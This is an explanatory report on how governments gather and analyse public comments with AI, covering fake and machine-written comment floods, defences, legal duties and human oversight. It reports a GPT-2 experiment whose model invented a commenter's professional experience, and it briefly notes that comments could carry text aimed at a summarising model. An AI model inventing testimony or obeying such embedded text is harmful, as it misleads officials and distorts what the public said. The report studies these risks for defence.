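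Fish and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2023 called generative social choice. With *n* people and *k* statements, any group of at least *n*/*k* people with a shared view should get a statement that represents it. In this example, with 100 people and five statements, that means any group of at least 20. A model writes the statement that a group of 20 people would support most strongly, and the software sets those 20 aside. The process repeats with the remaining 80, then 60, and so on. The majority ends up with three statements, the opponents with one and the small firms with one.

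Strictly, the guarantee is a little weaker. It rules out results where all 20 members of a group are left with statements they rate below some level when a single possible statement would have reached that level for all of them.

The mathematical guarantee assumes that the model can find the best statement and accurately predict how much each person will like it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found only a weak match between models' ratings and people's, which suggests that current models fall well short of this. The guarantee also doesn't cover groups below the threshold. The translator, as one person, isn't guaranteed a statement, and protecting a view held by 1% of participants would take 100 statements. In an open consultation, a campaign could gain a statement by recruiting enough people, so the method works best when the organizer chooses who takes part.

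### What random selection repairs and what it costs

In the invented country where 10% of adults but about 92% of comments oppose an AI bill, a random sample of 1,000 adults would contain about 100 opponents, give or take 19. The organizer doesn't need to know how strongly each side feels, because strength of feeling no longer affects who is included.

It still affects who accepts the invitation. If 20% of opponents and 10% of supporters agree to take part, opponents will make up 18% of the participants. That is nearly double their true share, but much closer to it than 92%. Balancing the panel by age, region or education would correct only part of this.

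The main drawback of random selection is that the panel may lack relevant knowledge. If one adult in 200 runs a business that the audit would ruin, a random panel of 100 has about a 61% chance of including none of these owners. An open call is likely to reach at least a few, because they have a reason to answer. Random selection also takes money and time, since organizers have to find people who weren't planning to take part, persuade them and usually pay them. A sensible design would collect arguments through an open call and then ask a random panel to weigh them. The panel would hear about the small firms, and the firms could not outweigh everyone else by writing more letters.

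### Simulated respondents

A cheaper approach is to have a model answer as people would instead of asking them. The best evidence for this comes from the Habermas Machine, which simulates its participants' votes to choose among the drafts. When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that this simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The software can rank 32 drafts in seconds, a task people would not want to do. Simulated respondents could also help an agency test a questionnaire before publishing it. Wuttke and colleagues had research assistants pose as difficult respondents to find faults in their interviewer, and a model could probably play many of those roles.

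However, the Habermas Machine starts from what each person has written, and the same people then vote on the result, so they can correct a bad prediction within minutes. When a model invents a respondent from an age, a job and a postcode, no real person checks the prediction. In the *DOCKET* test, for example, one model rarely opposed a proposal outright, so a government that relied on such comments could overestimate support for its plans.

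More accurate models may reduce these errors, but the government still can't learn from a simulated translator what a real audit would cost. It can get that information only from the translator or someone in the same position.

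## Records of mass, falsely attributed and machine-written comments

An official reading the translator's comment usually can't tell whether a translator sent it. Reporters and politicians often call suspicious comments "fake", a word they use for three different practices.

In a mass comment campaign, an organization supplies the text and real people send it. The senders may not have read the proposal, but they agreed to send the comment. Xie, in *GSA Moving to Deal with Mass and Fake Comments*, stresses that such campaigns are different from faking comments. A falsely attributed comment carries the name of a person who did not write or approve it. A machine-written comment is written by a language model, whoever sent it.

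A comment can be part of a mass campaign, falsely attributed or machine-written without being the other two. Ten thousand nurses can send the same letter under their own names. A forger can write one letter by hand and sign it with a neighbour's name. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a British service called Objector that uses AI to draft objections to planning applications for people upset about building near their homes. Those letters are machine-written, but they express the real objections of the people who send them.

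### The net neutrality comments

The best-documented flood of fake comments happened years before ChatGPT. Net neutrality rules stopped US internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging more for faster access to them. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal the rules and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021). Almost all of these came from three sources:

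| Source | Position on the repeal | Fake comments |
|---|---|---|
| A campaign that the broadband industry funded | For | Over 8.5 million |
| One 19-year-old in California | Against | Over 7.7 million |
| A group that investigators could not identify | Against | Over 1.6 million |

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. Its organizers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, according to internal documents. They hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing, to sign people up with advertisements and prizes such as gift cards. Nearly all of these companies instead invented the sign-ups using names and addresses they already had, and one took its names from a data breach.

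The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", though she criticized the organizers for ignoring warning signs. The penalties therefore fell on the contractors. Three lead generators agreed to pay more than $4.4 million in 2021, and three more companies $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Some had done the same thing elsewhere, including LCX, which invented responses used for about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the bureau that manages offshore drilling.

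None of this required a language model. Some senders varied their letters by swapping synonyms, as Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished*. One sentence had eight parts, each with three interchangeable phrases, which gives 3⁸ or 6,561 versions. A letter with two such sentences would have about 43 million versions, almost twice the number of comments the FCC received. Analysts could still trace these letters afterwards because every version had the same structure.

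The published figures still conflict. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), a law review article, reports that the attorney general found 9.3 million comments under false identities. That equals the sum of the two groups against the repeal, so the article seems to have left out the industry's 8.5 million. An earlier analysis that Weiss cites counted only about 5 million comments against the repeal, real and fake together. Investigators later found more fake comments than that on the same side.

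Removing duplicates doesn't reveal public opinion either. By one estimate, only about 800,000 of the comments were unique and authentic, and more than 99% of those opposed the repeal. But if 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, about 4 million were not, and the estimate leaves out most of those, which were probably form letters from real people.

### A test with a language model

Weiss wanted to know whether a language model could flood a consultation with comments that didn't follow a recognizable template. In October 2019, he chose a federal website that was collecting comments on Idaho's plan to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states.

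The model generated about 179,000 comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A program submitted these over four days, and they made up 55.3% of the 1,810 comments on the plan. The site appeared to block his computer after 897 comments, but the program sent the other 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss had tagged each comment so that officials could find it, and he then withdrew them all.

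Weiss also paid people online to judge whether comments came from a person or a bot. The 108 who passed a screening test with obvious examples were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. These reviewers were not officials who knew the subject, and they saw only short comments. Weiss had also discarded about half of the machine-written comments he read. Current models write long, coherent letters without this filtering, so the experiment probably understates how easy such a flood would be today.

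The content of the comments matters more for a summary than their number. Because the model had learned from real comments, it mostly repeated arguments that people had already made, such as that paperwork would cause eligible people to lose their insurance. But it also invented experience, as in one comment that claimed to come from a social worker with more than 35 years in Idaho. That comment would have added nothing to a list of arguments, but an official collecting evidence from professionals might have believed it.

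### Whether campaigns change decisions

Organizations pay for comment campaigns because they expect them to work, but researchers have had trouble showing that they do. *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, from Judge-Lord's dissertation on US rulemaking, reports that advocacy groups' campaigns produced most public participation. Public interest groups ran the great majority of these campaigns, and a few large national organizations dominated. Business groups ran fewer campaigns, but theirs were more strongly associated with success.

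Many letters siding with business may surprise officials and change their view of public opinion. But businesses may also run campaigns mainly when they think a campaign will help, and the data can't separate these explanations. Of the factors a coalition could control, only its number of allies in Congress clearly predicted success. Big campaigns tend to coincide with more attention from Congress, so the letters may work mostly by attracting politicians.

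When commenters raised environmental justice (whether pollution falls unfairly on some groups), agencies were more likely to discuss it in the final rule, and more so when more people raised it. But discussing the concern did not necessarily mean acting on it. If the draft rule already covered environmental justice, agencies were less likely to change that discussion when the rule drew more comments.

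*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* concludes that such comments are not a crisis and that there was no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. One reason is that federal agencies mainly look for technical information, so a forged letter that only states an opinion has little effect. Brookings warns that generative AI could change this by adding convincing but invented evidence to forged letters. A summary written by a model could also give forged opinion letters more influence if the model gives weight to the number of comments, as Claude may have done in Raso's test.

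The interviews behind that article date from 2020 and cover federal agencies that employ staff to sort through comments. Its reassurance is less useful to a local board whose members vote in public and rarely hear from anyone.

### The Southern California vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025, its board considered rules that would have charged fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set rising sales targets for electric ones. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. In June, the board rejected the rules seven to five.

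The emails came through CiviClick, a Washington firm that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The district's staff became suspicious and wrote to 172 of the supposed senders, as Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three knew nothing about it.

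Three denials are enough to show that something went wrong, but not how often. Even if the five had been a random sample of all the senders, the share who knew nothing about their email could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because people whose names were misused have more reason to answer than people who clicked a button months ago and forgot. Among the 172, the number who had not sent an email could be anywhere from three to 170.

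Other signs are just as hard to interpret. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. That suggests carelessness, which could occur in a real form letter or a forged one. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, but a platform can send email on behalf of real people with their consent.

Nobody outside the campaign knows whether AI wrote any of the emails. CiviClick's website advertises AI help with writing messages, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of that denial. The district has not concluded that AI was involved, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Even so, the committee analysis of June 2026 quotes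 the California bill's author as saying that the newspaper had reported 20,000 comments "generated by AI". If the three people who denied writing were telling the truth, someone misused their names, which would be equally wrong whether AI or a person wrote the emails.

Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who ran the campaign, describes it as ordinary outreach. He told the newspaper that the district had done a poor job of explaining what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick made it easy for people to contact the board. He said almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups had also opposed the rules. Clevinger said the firm had contacted more than half a million people, or about 25 for every email the campaign produced.

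Klink did not say who paid. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. In a sponsored magazine article, he said that CiviClick had guaranteed its results and met its targets early. A contractor that guarantees a number of messages has a reason to invent some if it can't find enough real supporters, as the lead generators did in 2017. There is no proof that CiviClick did this.

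People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The rules would have passed if two members had switched sides, so even a small influence could have been decisive. But the board was also under pressure from a US attorney, who had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and from the about 250 people who joined the meeting in person or online, many of them worried about cost. Nobody has shown that the emails changed a particular member's vote.

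### Later cases and a new law

Similar complaints have come from other places. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails that supported a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders told them they had not written the emails. Officials in several communities have received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

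In the San Francisco Bay Area, a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about a rule on gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reported that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same quarter, but the council would not say what the money was for. The air district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. There were far fewer letters than in the Los Angeles case, which suggests that a local campaign may not need thousands to get officials' attention.

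The most detailed recent figures come from New Mexico, where developers want a permit to run gas-powered fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a data centre for Oracle and OpenAI. Bowling (2026) reports in *New Mexico AG finds 'substantial share' of Project Jupiter public comments* that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, analysed all 17,419 comments on the permit. About 60% were copies of one letter supporting it, sent from roughly 9,000 internet addresses. Another 4,700, mostly opposed, came from just 17 addresses, an average of about 276 each. If those groups don't overlap, about 2,100 to 2,700 comments belong to neither.

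A form letter sent from thousands of addresses could have come from thousands of real supporters, since the project's website offered one. But some residents said canvassers had approached them and their names had then appeared on letters of support without their permission. The 4,700 comments could have come from a few people running software, or from an organization that typed in letters it had collected on paper. Torrez also found that 22 comments in the names of officials, local governments and organizations had all come from one computer. Several of the officials told him they had not authorized the comments.

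Torrez wrote that his findings did not show who was responsible for any particular comment, and his investigation was still open in October 2026. He asked the state's environment department to set the flagged comments aside, mark them as unverified and consider reopening the comment period if it could not verify them. The department had already changed its comment website in August, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026).

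These figures concern where comments came from, and good measurements of how many comments language models write are hard to find. The British health department estimated that bots sent 77% of the replies on smoking and vaping, but that doesn't show how many a language model wrote, because a bot can send text that a person wrote.

California's legislature responded to the air-quality cases with a law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), excludes AI systems from the "persons" who can comment under several state laws and bars anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency. People may still use AI for their own comments, as long as they send no more than a person ordinarily would. The final votes were 74 to 0 in the Assembly and 37 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026).

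Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill because they thought it would make participation harder without doing much about fraud. They have a point about fraud, because the new ban applies only when someone uses AI. A firm that copied names from a mailing list onto letters it wrote without AI would have to be prosecuted under some other law. The law also lets agencies use detection tools that AI companies must provide. According to the committee's analysis, these tools cover images, audio and video, so they could help with a faked speaker at an online hearing but probably not with 20,000 emails.

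### How a flood changes a count

An invented example shows how much rewording matters. Suppose a consultation on the AI labelling bill receives 1,000 genuine comments, 400 of them opposed to the bill. A campaign then sends 4,000 letters against it.

If the letters are identical, software collapses them into one, and 401 of the 1,001 distinct comments are opposed, still about 40%. If a language model has reworded every letter so that the software treats each as a separate comment, 4,400 of 5,000 are opposed, or 88%. In general, if *g* genuine comments include an opposed share *p*, and *f* campaign letters get past the software, the reported share is

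(*pg* + *f*) / (*g* + *f*).

Good software would catch some of the reworded letters, but it would have to catch nearly all of them:

| Share of the 4,000 letters caught | Letters still counted | Reported share opposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 88% |
| 90% | 400 | 57% |
| 95% | 200 | 50% |
| 99% | 40 | 42% |

Two hundred surviving letters are enough to make the opponents as numerous as the supporters. A campaign could therefore send far fewer letters and still make a minority look like a majority.

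The list of arguments would barely change. If all 4,000 letters complain about the cost of audits, and some genuine opponents had already raised that complaint, the letters add no new argument. At most, the campaign adds the few points that no one else made.

But a flood can still keep a rare argument off the list if analysts build the list from a sample. Suppose ten of the 1,000 genuine comments ask for an exemption for small firms. A random sample of 200 has about an 89% chance of including at least one. After the flood raises the total to 5,000 comments, the chance drops to about 34%. Analysts should therefore group the campaign letters before they draw the sample, or draw a separate sample from the remaining comments.

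The right percentage depends on who sent the identical letters. If 4,000 real people did, then 88% of participants opposed the bill, and collapsing the letters hides most of those opponents. If one person sent them all, 40% is much closer. We can't tell which happened from the text of the letters, and neither percentage is an estimate of public opinion.

### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to limit how fast anyone can submit comments. On nine occasions in 2017, the FCC received more than 75,000 comments in a single second. Participants in the meeting that the GW Regulatory Studies Center summarized said the FCC allowed bulk filing, did not check identities and was reluctant to use CAPTCHAs, the small puzzles meant to stop automated programs. Regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use, now has CAPTCHAs on its form and limits organizations that submit through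 its automated channel to 500 comments an hour.

At that rate, sending 22 million comments through one account would take about five years, but sending 4,000 would take eight hours. The limit is therefore better at keeping the website running than at preventing someone from manipulating a count. Every agency should probably have one, since it hardly affects genuine commenters. CAPTCHAs burden commenters more, especially some disabled people, and they are a weaker barrier now that AI agents can use websites.

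An agency can guard against false attribution with an identity check, such as emailing each sender a link and counting the comment only if the sender clicks it. When the Southern California district asked people long after the event, only two of 172 confirmed their emails. Discarding the rest would have excluded every genuine sender who ignored the message. A link that arrives within seconds, while the person is still at the screen, would lose far fewer genuine senders, but it would not stop a forger who controls the email addresses.

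Stronger checks, such as requiring an identity document, would stop more forgers but also discourage more people from commenting. Someone who wants to criticize an employer may not want to give a name. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told Planning Magazine that fear of data leaks already discourages some people, and she suggested asking only for a postcode. A postcode is easy to invent, so asking for one is better at excluding honest people from outside the area than at catching fraud. In the same article, the Berkeley professor Nader Afzalan suggested verifying people first and then letting them comment anonymously. That would protect them from their employers, but they would have to trust the agency to keep their names separate from their comments.

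Detecting machine-written text is a poor substitute for checking identity. Brookings points out that detection tools are not fully reliable and that a real person may have submitted machine-written text. Even a perfect detector would flag a comment from a translator who asked a chatbot to correct a few sentences, and it would miss every forged letter typed by a person. Relying on detection would mostly harm people who need help with writing.

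Grouping comments by meaning can catch reworded letters that share no phrases, but people who agree with a campaign often make the same argument on their own. Suppose the software wrongly puts 100 of the 400 genuine opponents in the campaign's group. Then only 301 of the remaining 901 entries oppose the bill, and the reported share falls from 40% to 33%. A dishonest supporter of the bill could exploit this by sending crude letters against it, hoping officials would discount the real opponents along with the fakes.

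Agencies can reduce this harm by grouping letters without deleting them, and by having someone read whatever each sender added. Records of internet addresses and submission times help agencies tell a campaign from a coincidence, as they did in New Mexico, but a shared address might belong to a library that several senders used. These records are sensitive, and outsiders who want to check the agency's work usually can't see them.

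Reporting arguments instead of counts removes most of the reward for sending thousands of letters. It also disadvantages honest campaigns, because 10,000 nurses who send the same letter get one line in the summary, just as a single nurse would. Judge-Lord's finding on environmental justice suggests that large numbers of comments sometimes lead agencies to address a concern they would otherwise have skipped. A list of arguments can also include invented evidence, so staff need to check any fact that could change the decision, whoever supplied it. Comments may also contain text aimed at the model, so staff should compare some of its output with the original comments.

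Plummer worries that every new barrier will discourage real people while fakes make all comments less credible, which he calls "a race to the bottom". An agency can avoid some of that by labelling doubtful comments instead of silently removing them. In the invented consultation, it could report that 40% of 1,000 varied comments opposed the bill, that another 4,000 letters made a single argument about the cost of audits, and that it could not confirm who sent those letters.

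## What officials owe the people they consult

After an agency labels the comments it can't trust, it still has obligations to the people who wrote the others. These obligations differ between countries, and in the United States they depend heavily on whether the agency proposed a rule or only asked for information.

### The legal duty to consider comments

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to let people submit "written data, views, or arguments" on a proposed rule, and to consider them before publishing the final version. Courts have added a duty to answer significant comments. Corcoran (2023), in *Preserving Democratic Legitimacy in the Application of A.I. to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, explains which comments are significant. There is no exact test, but a 1977 appeals court ruling describes them as relevant points that would require a change to the rule if accepted,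 or that cast doubt on whether the agency's position is reasonable. The agency can ignore speculation unsupported by facts or policy reasons. Anyone who thinks an agency broke these requirements can go to court, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026).

That definition doesn't depend on how many people make a point. If the AI labelling bill were a proposed federal rule, the translator would have a fair claim to an answer, because the comment asks for a specific change and gives a reason. Letters that only said "I oppose this rule" would have no such claim, even if there were ten thousand of them. A model that counts common themes well but overlooks single comments would therefore fail at the part of the job that matters most in court.

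English courts apply a test that the barrister Stephen Sedley proposed in a 1985 case about school closures in Brent, London, and that the UK Supreme Court endorsed in 2014. A public body must consult while it can still change its mind, give people enough information to respond intelligently, allow enough time, and conscientiously take the responses into account when it decides. The test applies even if the body wasn't required to consult. A British consultation on AI policy can therefore carry a duty that a US request for information usually doesn't, although it doesn't require officials to answer each significant point.

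### Whether a model's reading counts

Neither duty requires the decision-maker to read every comment. In a 1936 case about fees at the Kansas City stockyards, the US Supreme Court held that the official who decides must consider the evidence, but that competent subordinates may sift and analyse it first. British ministers also rely on summaries by civil servants, although a summary that omits something the minister had to consider can make the decision unlawful. By the same reasoning, a model could lawfully sort comments as long as officials then consider the arguments, though whether software can count as a "competent subordinate" is still an open question.

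Governing for Impact, a legal policy group, argues on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog that US law can plausibly be read to require substantive human involvement in rulemaking, which would stop agencies from handing it over entirely to AI. No court has decided that the law requires this.

An agency is probably more likely to lose a case for missing an argument than for using a language model. A court can set a rule aside if the agency fails to answer a significant comment, whether an employee or a model overlooked it. Lee reported that former federal officials had warned that courts may overturn actions involving AI.

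No court seems to have ruled yet on using a model to read public comments. The closest decision came in May 2026, when Judge Colleen McMahon stopped the National Endowment for the Humanities from carrying out about $100 million in grant cuts, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). Officials from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, had used ChatGPT to help choose which grants to cut. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) reports that they had it sort grants by whether each involved diversity, equity and inclusion.

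That task resembles theme mapping, since in both a model reads a text and decides whether a label applies. The judge strongly criticized how the officials used ChatGPT. But she also found that the cuts were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to order them. The ruling therefore gives little guidance for an agency that has authority to make a rule and checks the model's work.

### What Canada's guidance requires

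Where the law imposes no duty, commenters depend on the government's own policies. The Government of Canada's unusually detailed *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* sets out six principles under the acronym FASTER: fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. Under the guide, federal institutions should take responsibility for what the tools generate, identify it as AI-generated and document their decisions. Officials who develop policy should validate any generated content used as evidence and be open about significant uses of AI, including in stakeholder engagement. They should not use the tools to recommend, make or interpret policy.

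At a minimum, officials should name the system and its version. They may also want to say why they used it and how far they reviewed the output. ISED met much of this minimum by naming its four models, although commenters learned little about how well the models worked. In one of the guide's examples, staff producing a newsletter with AI summaries of articles could disclose how much of the text came from the tool and what they did to make sure it was accurate. Officials running a national consultation should disclose at least that much.

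Canada has stricter rules for automated decisions, including a mandatory impact assessment, but they cover administrative decisions about clients, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A summary of views on AI strategy doesn't decide anyone's case, so the rules probably don't cover it. The guide also advises officials not to use generative AI "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed". If officials took this literally, they could not use a model to count comments.

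### Testing a model against the purposes of commenting

A pipeline can satisfy the law and still defeat some of the purposes of consulting the public. Corcoran identifies four functions of commenting on US rules and asks how software would affect each. He wrote mainly about sentiment analysis, so some of his objections apply less to current models.

**Accuracy.** Agencies learn things from comments that they didn't already know. Corcoran expects software to help by processing comments that officials have no time to read. The experiments on stance and common themes mostly support him, but they give less reason to trust software with rare arguments, which are often the ones an agency most needs to hear.

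**Accountability and judicial review.** A judge can compare the objections to a rule with the agency's answers, but no judge can read a million comments. Corcoran suggests that judges could more easily review a report that groups the comments and gives the agency's answer to each group. Some comments too minor to be answered alone might also be answered as part of a group.

The agency would have to explain how the software formed the groups, which Corcoran thinks could be hard. The Center for Progressive Reform adds that nobody can be sure a model's explanation of its output is the real reason for it. This is a serious problem if a model makes a decision, but less so if it only labels comments, because a judge can read a comment and check its label. Omissions are also easier to find in court than elsewhere, because the person who made the missing argument can point it out, though this protects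 a trade association with lawyers much better than the translator.

Corcoran considers two theories of democratic legitimacy. If legitimacy comes from following the majority, software makes little difference, because comments don't reliably show what the majority wants. If it comes from officials weighing competing reasons, software could do real harm, because sentiment analysis reduces comments to votes for and against and leaves out the reasons. Current models can extract reasons and conditions, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2023. But an agency can still choose a tool that gives each commenter one of three stances, as the CDC did.

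Corcoran borrows the phrase "the right to be taken seriously" from the law professor Jonathan Weinberg, who traces the idea to the constitutional right to petition the government. Early in US history, the House of Representatives had petitions read aloud on the floor, and about 80% of those it sent to temporary committees received a written report. Courts no longer interpret the right to petition as requiring the government to listen or reply. Corcoran argues that even a perfect model might leave people feeling less heard, because having an official read your own words is different from having software categorize them. He concedes that this depends on whether the commenter knows about the software. Hiding it would be a poor solution, since commenters might reasonably feel deceived if they found out.

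Corcoran still thinks agencies should accept these risks, at least on a trial basis. He argues that the same values suffer when officials have too little time to consider the comments. He compares the software to cost-benefit analysis, which agencies use to add up many people's interests and which can also hide a heavy loss to a small group. He recommends that officials ask at the start whether software suits the particular rule, and that they judge each argument regardless of how many people made it.

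### The comparison with current practice

Sorting letters by hand also reduces them to labels, and officials who do it may rely on a sample or on contractors' work. Comparing a model with an official who carefully reads everything is unfair if no such official exists. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher argues that none of the risks of using a model is entirely new, because senior officials have always had to delegate work to people who make mistakes.

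An invented example shows what commenters could gain. Suppose a consultation receives 25,000 comments and staff read a random 2,000. Alternatively, a model processes all 25,000 and correctly tags 90% of the comments that make a given point, with independent errors. The table gives the chance that at least one comment making the point is read by staff or correctly tagged by the model:

| People who make the point | Staff read 2,000 comments | Model, theme on the list | Model, theme missing from the list |
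|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 90% | 0% |
| 10 | 57% | Over 99.9% | 0% |
| 50 | 98% | Over 99.9% | 0% |

The model does far better than the sample when the theme is on the list, especially for someone like the translator. If the theme is missing, a point raised by fifty people is no more likely to be noticed than a point raised by one, unless somebody reads the comments that fit no theme. The model's errors may also not be independent. If it misreads a certain way of asking for an exemption, it will probably misread every comment that uses that wording.

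A model that sorts all the comments can make the same mistake throughout, whereas ten junior employees sharing the work would make different ones. A manager can also ask an employee why they set a letter aside, and the employee has a professional reputation to protect.

Ascher therefore treats the comparison with junior staff as a reason for close supervision. Agencies shouldn't produce more AI output than their staff have time to check. They should ask a model the same question more than once, since different answers are a sign of uncertainty. Reviewers should see the prompts, because a leading question can produce the answer its author wanted. Ascher is unsure whether agencies should use models at all to summarize thousands of comments, because such summaries are so hard to check.

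Whether officials should use a model to read comments probably depends on what staff would otherwise do. If staff would read only a sample, they can still read it and use a model on the rest, which is better than ignoring them. If a technical request for information draws 80 comments, officials should read them all themselves.

### What the public accepts

The best evidence on public attitudes comes from the Department for Transport's *Using AI in consultations and correspondence* (2023). In July and August that year, the consultancy Thinks Insight & Strategy held three-hour workshops in London, Newport and Glasgow with 71 members of the public. It also interviewed ten people who had responded to a consultation or written to a public body, and nine people from transport organizations.

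Most members of the public were comfortable with AI analysing consultation responses, more so than with AI drafting replies to letters. They saw analysing responses as data analysis, which they expected AI to be good at, and they didn't expect a personal answer to a consultation response. Their most common worry was accuracy. They thought AI might misread sarcasm, slang, poor English or long answers that make several points, though some added that people would struggle with these too. Participants in Glasgow tended to be more sceptical than those in London and Newport, but the groups were too small to show a regional difference.

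Workshop participants gave these views after watching a demonstration of ChatGPT and hearing how the department planned to reduce the risks. Most had little or no experience of consultations. The study is therefore decent evidence that people will accept the idea once officials have explained it, but weak evidence of what the public thinks without that explanation. In a 2024 survey by the Office for National Statistics, which the Department for Transport cites in its evaluation, only 30% of respondents said they would trust the government to use AI for some of its tasks. That question was much broader, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

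The participants' comfort also depended on human oversight. They liked that people would still write the final report, and felt reassured that staff would find and fix the AI's mistakes. The workshops can't show whether participants would have been as comfortable had they known that the department would later make a formal check of the labels optional.

The nine people from transport organizations broadly accepted the idea but had more doubts. They worried that AI might disregard an important point that only one respondent made, or miss implied meanings that an experienced official would notice. They also cared more about quality than speed. Some thought that governments publish results late because ministers dislike the findings, not because the analysis is slow. If they are right, faster sorting will save staff time, but commenters won't get an answer much sooner.

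### What agency staff want from it

The people who read comments for a living are more divided. Erickson's *AI and Public Comment* reports on 26 interviews with staff at federal agencies and at state agencies in Oregon and Washington, as part of research on environmental rulemaking. The staff hoped that AI would save time, reduce errors and bias, and help them consider the public's views better. They feared that it would lose context, give inconsistent answers or take too long to check. They also worried that managers might use the time saved to demand more work instead of better work, and that staff might lose their skill at writing and critical thinking.

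One interviewee expected colleagues to take offence at the suggestion that AI could replace their expertise, and was unwilling to save time by giving up human contact with worried people. Another, who liked AI, used it to find which letters discussed a subject and then read those letters. The published slides don't show how many people held each view, so the interviews are better for understanding the concerns than for measuring support.

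Using a model as an index fits the legal duties well, because an official still considers the actual comment. It also limits the harm from a false summary. But as with keyword search, officials need another way to find unexpected arguments.

### Why human review is a weak safeguard

The public, agency staff and Ascher all rely on people to catch a model's mistakes. But in the British trials, reviewers worked quickly and usually started from the model's labels. Canada's guide warns of automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated result even when other information contradicts it.

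In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and argued that people are often unable to do the job these policies give them. He also argued that a promise of human review can make a flawed tool seem acceptable and can shift the blame from those who chose the tool to the employee who failed to correct it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show that a tool is appropriate, and that people can oversee it effectively, before using it.

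His article covers government algorithms in general, many of which help decide individual cases. A wrong label on a comment does less harm than a wrong decision about bail, but his proposal still suits consultations because the test is easy to run. An agency could plant wrong labels and publish the share that its reviewers corrected before asking the public to trust the process.

Workload also limits human review. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each comment can check 1,200 comments in 40 hours. That is 24% of a consultation with 5,000 comments, but only 0.24% of one with 500,000. If the 1,200 are a random sample, the reviewer can estimate the overall error rate about equally well in both cases. But in the larger consultation, almost all the comments the model misread will fall outside the sample and go uncorrected.

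*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Control includes keeping the ability to do the work without the model. An official who has never built a list of themes by hand will probably find it harder to notice when the model's list is missing something. An agency could protect that skill by having staff sort the responses to one question in each consultation before they see the model's results. Comparing the two would also test the model.

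### Checks that outsiders can use

Commenters, journalists and researchers can find errors that overworked staff miss, but they need the right material. At a minimum, an agency should publish the names and versions of its models, its prompts, and every version of the theme list. Corcoran would add the names of outside contractors and examples of the text that counted towards each label. He points out that agencies have little reason to keep this secret. A tax authority might fear that people would evade an algorithm if they knew how it worked, but a consultation has no such loopholes. Prompts may be an exception before the deadline, when someone could use them to write comments designed to steer the model, so it is safer to publish them afterwards.

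US law may already require some of this. Corcoran cites law professor Catherine Sharkey's argument that agencies may have to disclose the data used to train an AI system, because a 1977 ruling requires them to disclose the basic data behind a rule. An agency that uses a commercial model usually can't provide the model's training data. But the same reasoning might cover prompts and theme lists, which the agency has and which affect the result more directly.

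Outsiders sometimes have to sue to learn even whether an agency used AI on comments, as Student Defense (2025) did with the Education Department. Democracy Forward, another advocacy group, sued four agencies for records on the use of AI to dismantle regulations. Chemnick (2025) reported in *How EPA could use AI in the endangerment repeal* that the Environmental Protection Agency has at least announced that it may use AI to help read and answer comments on "certain rulemakings". But people can't learn from such a general notice whether a model will read their own comments.

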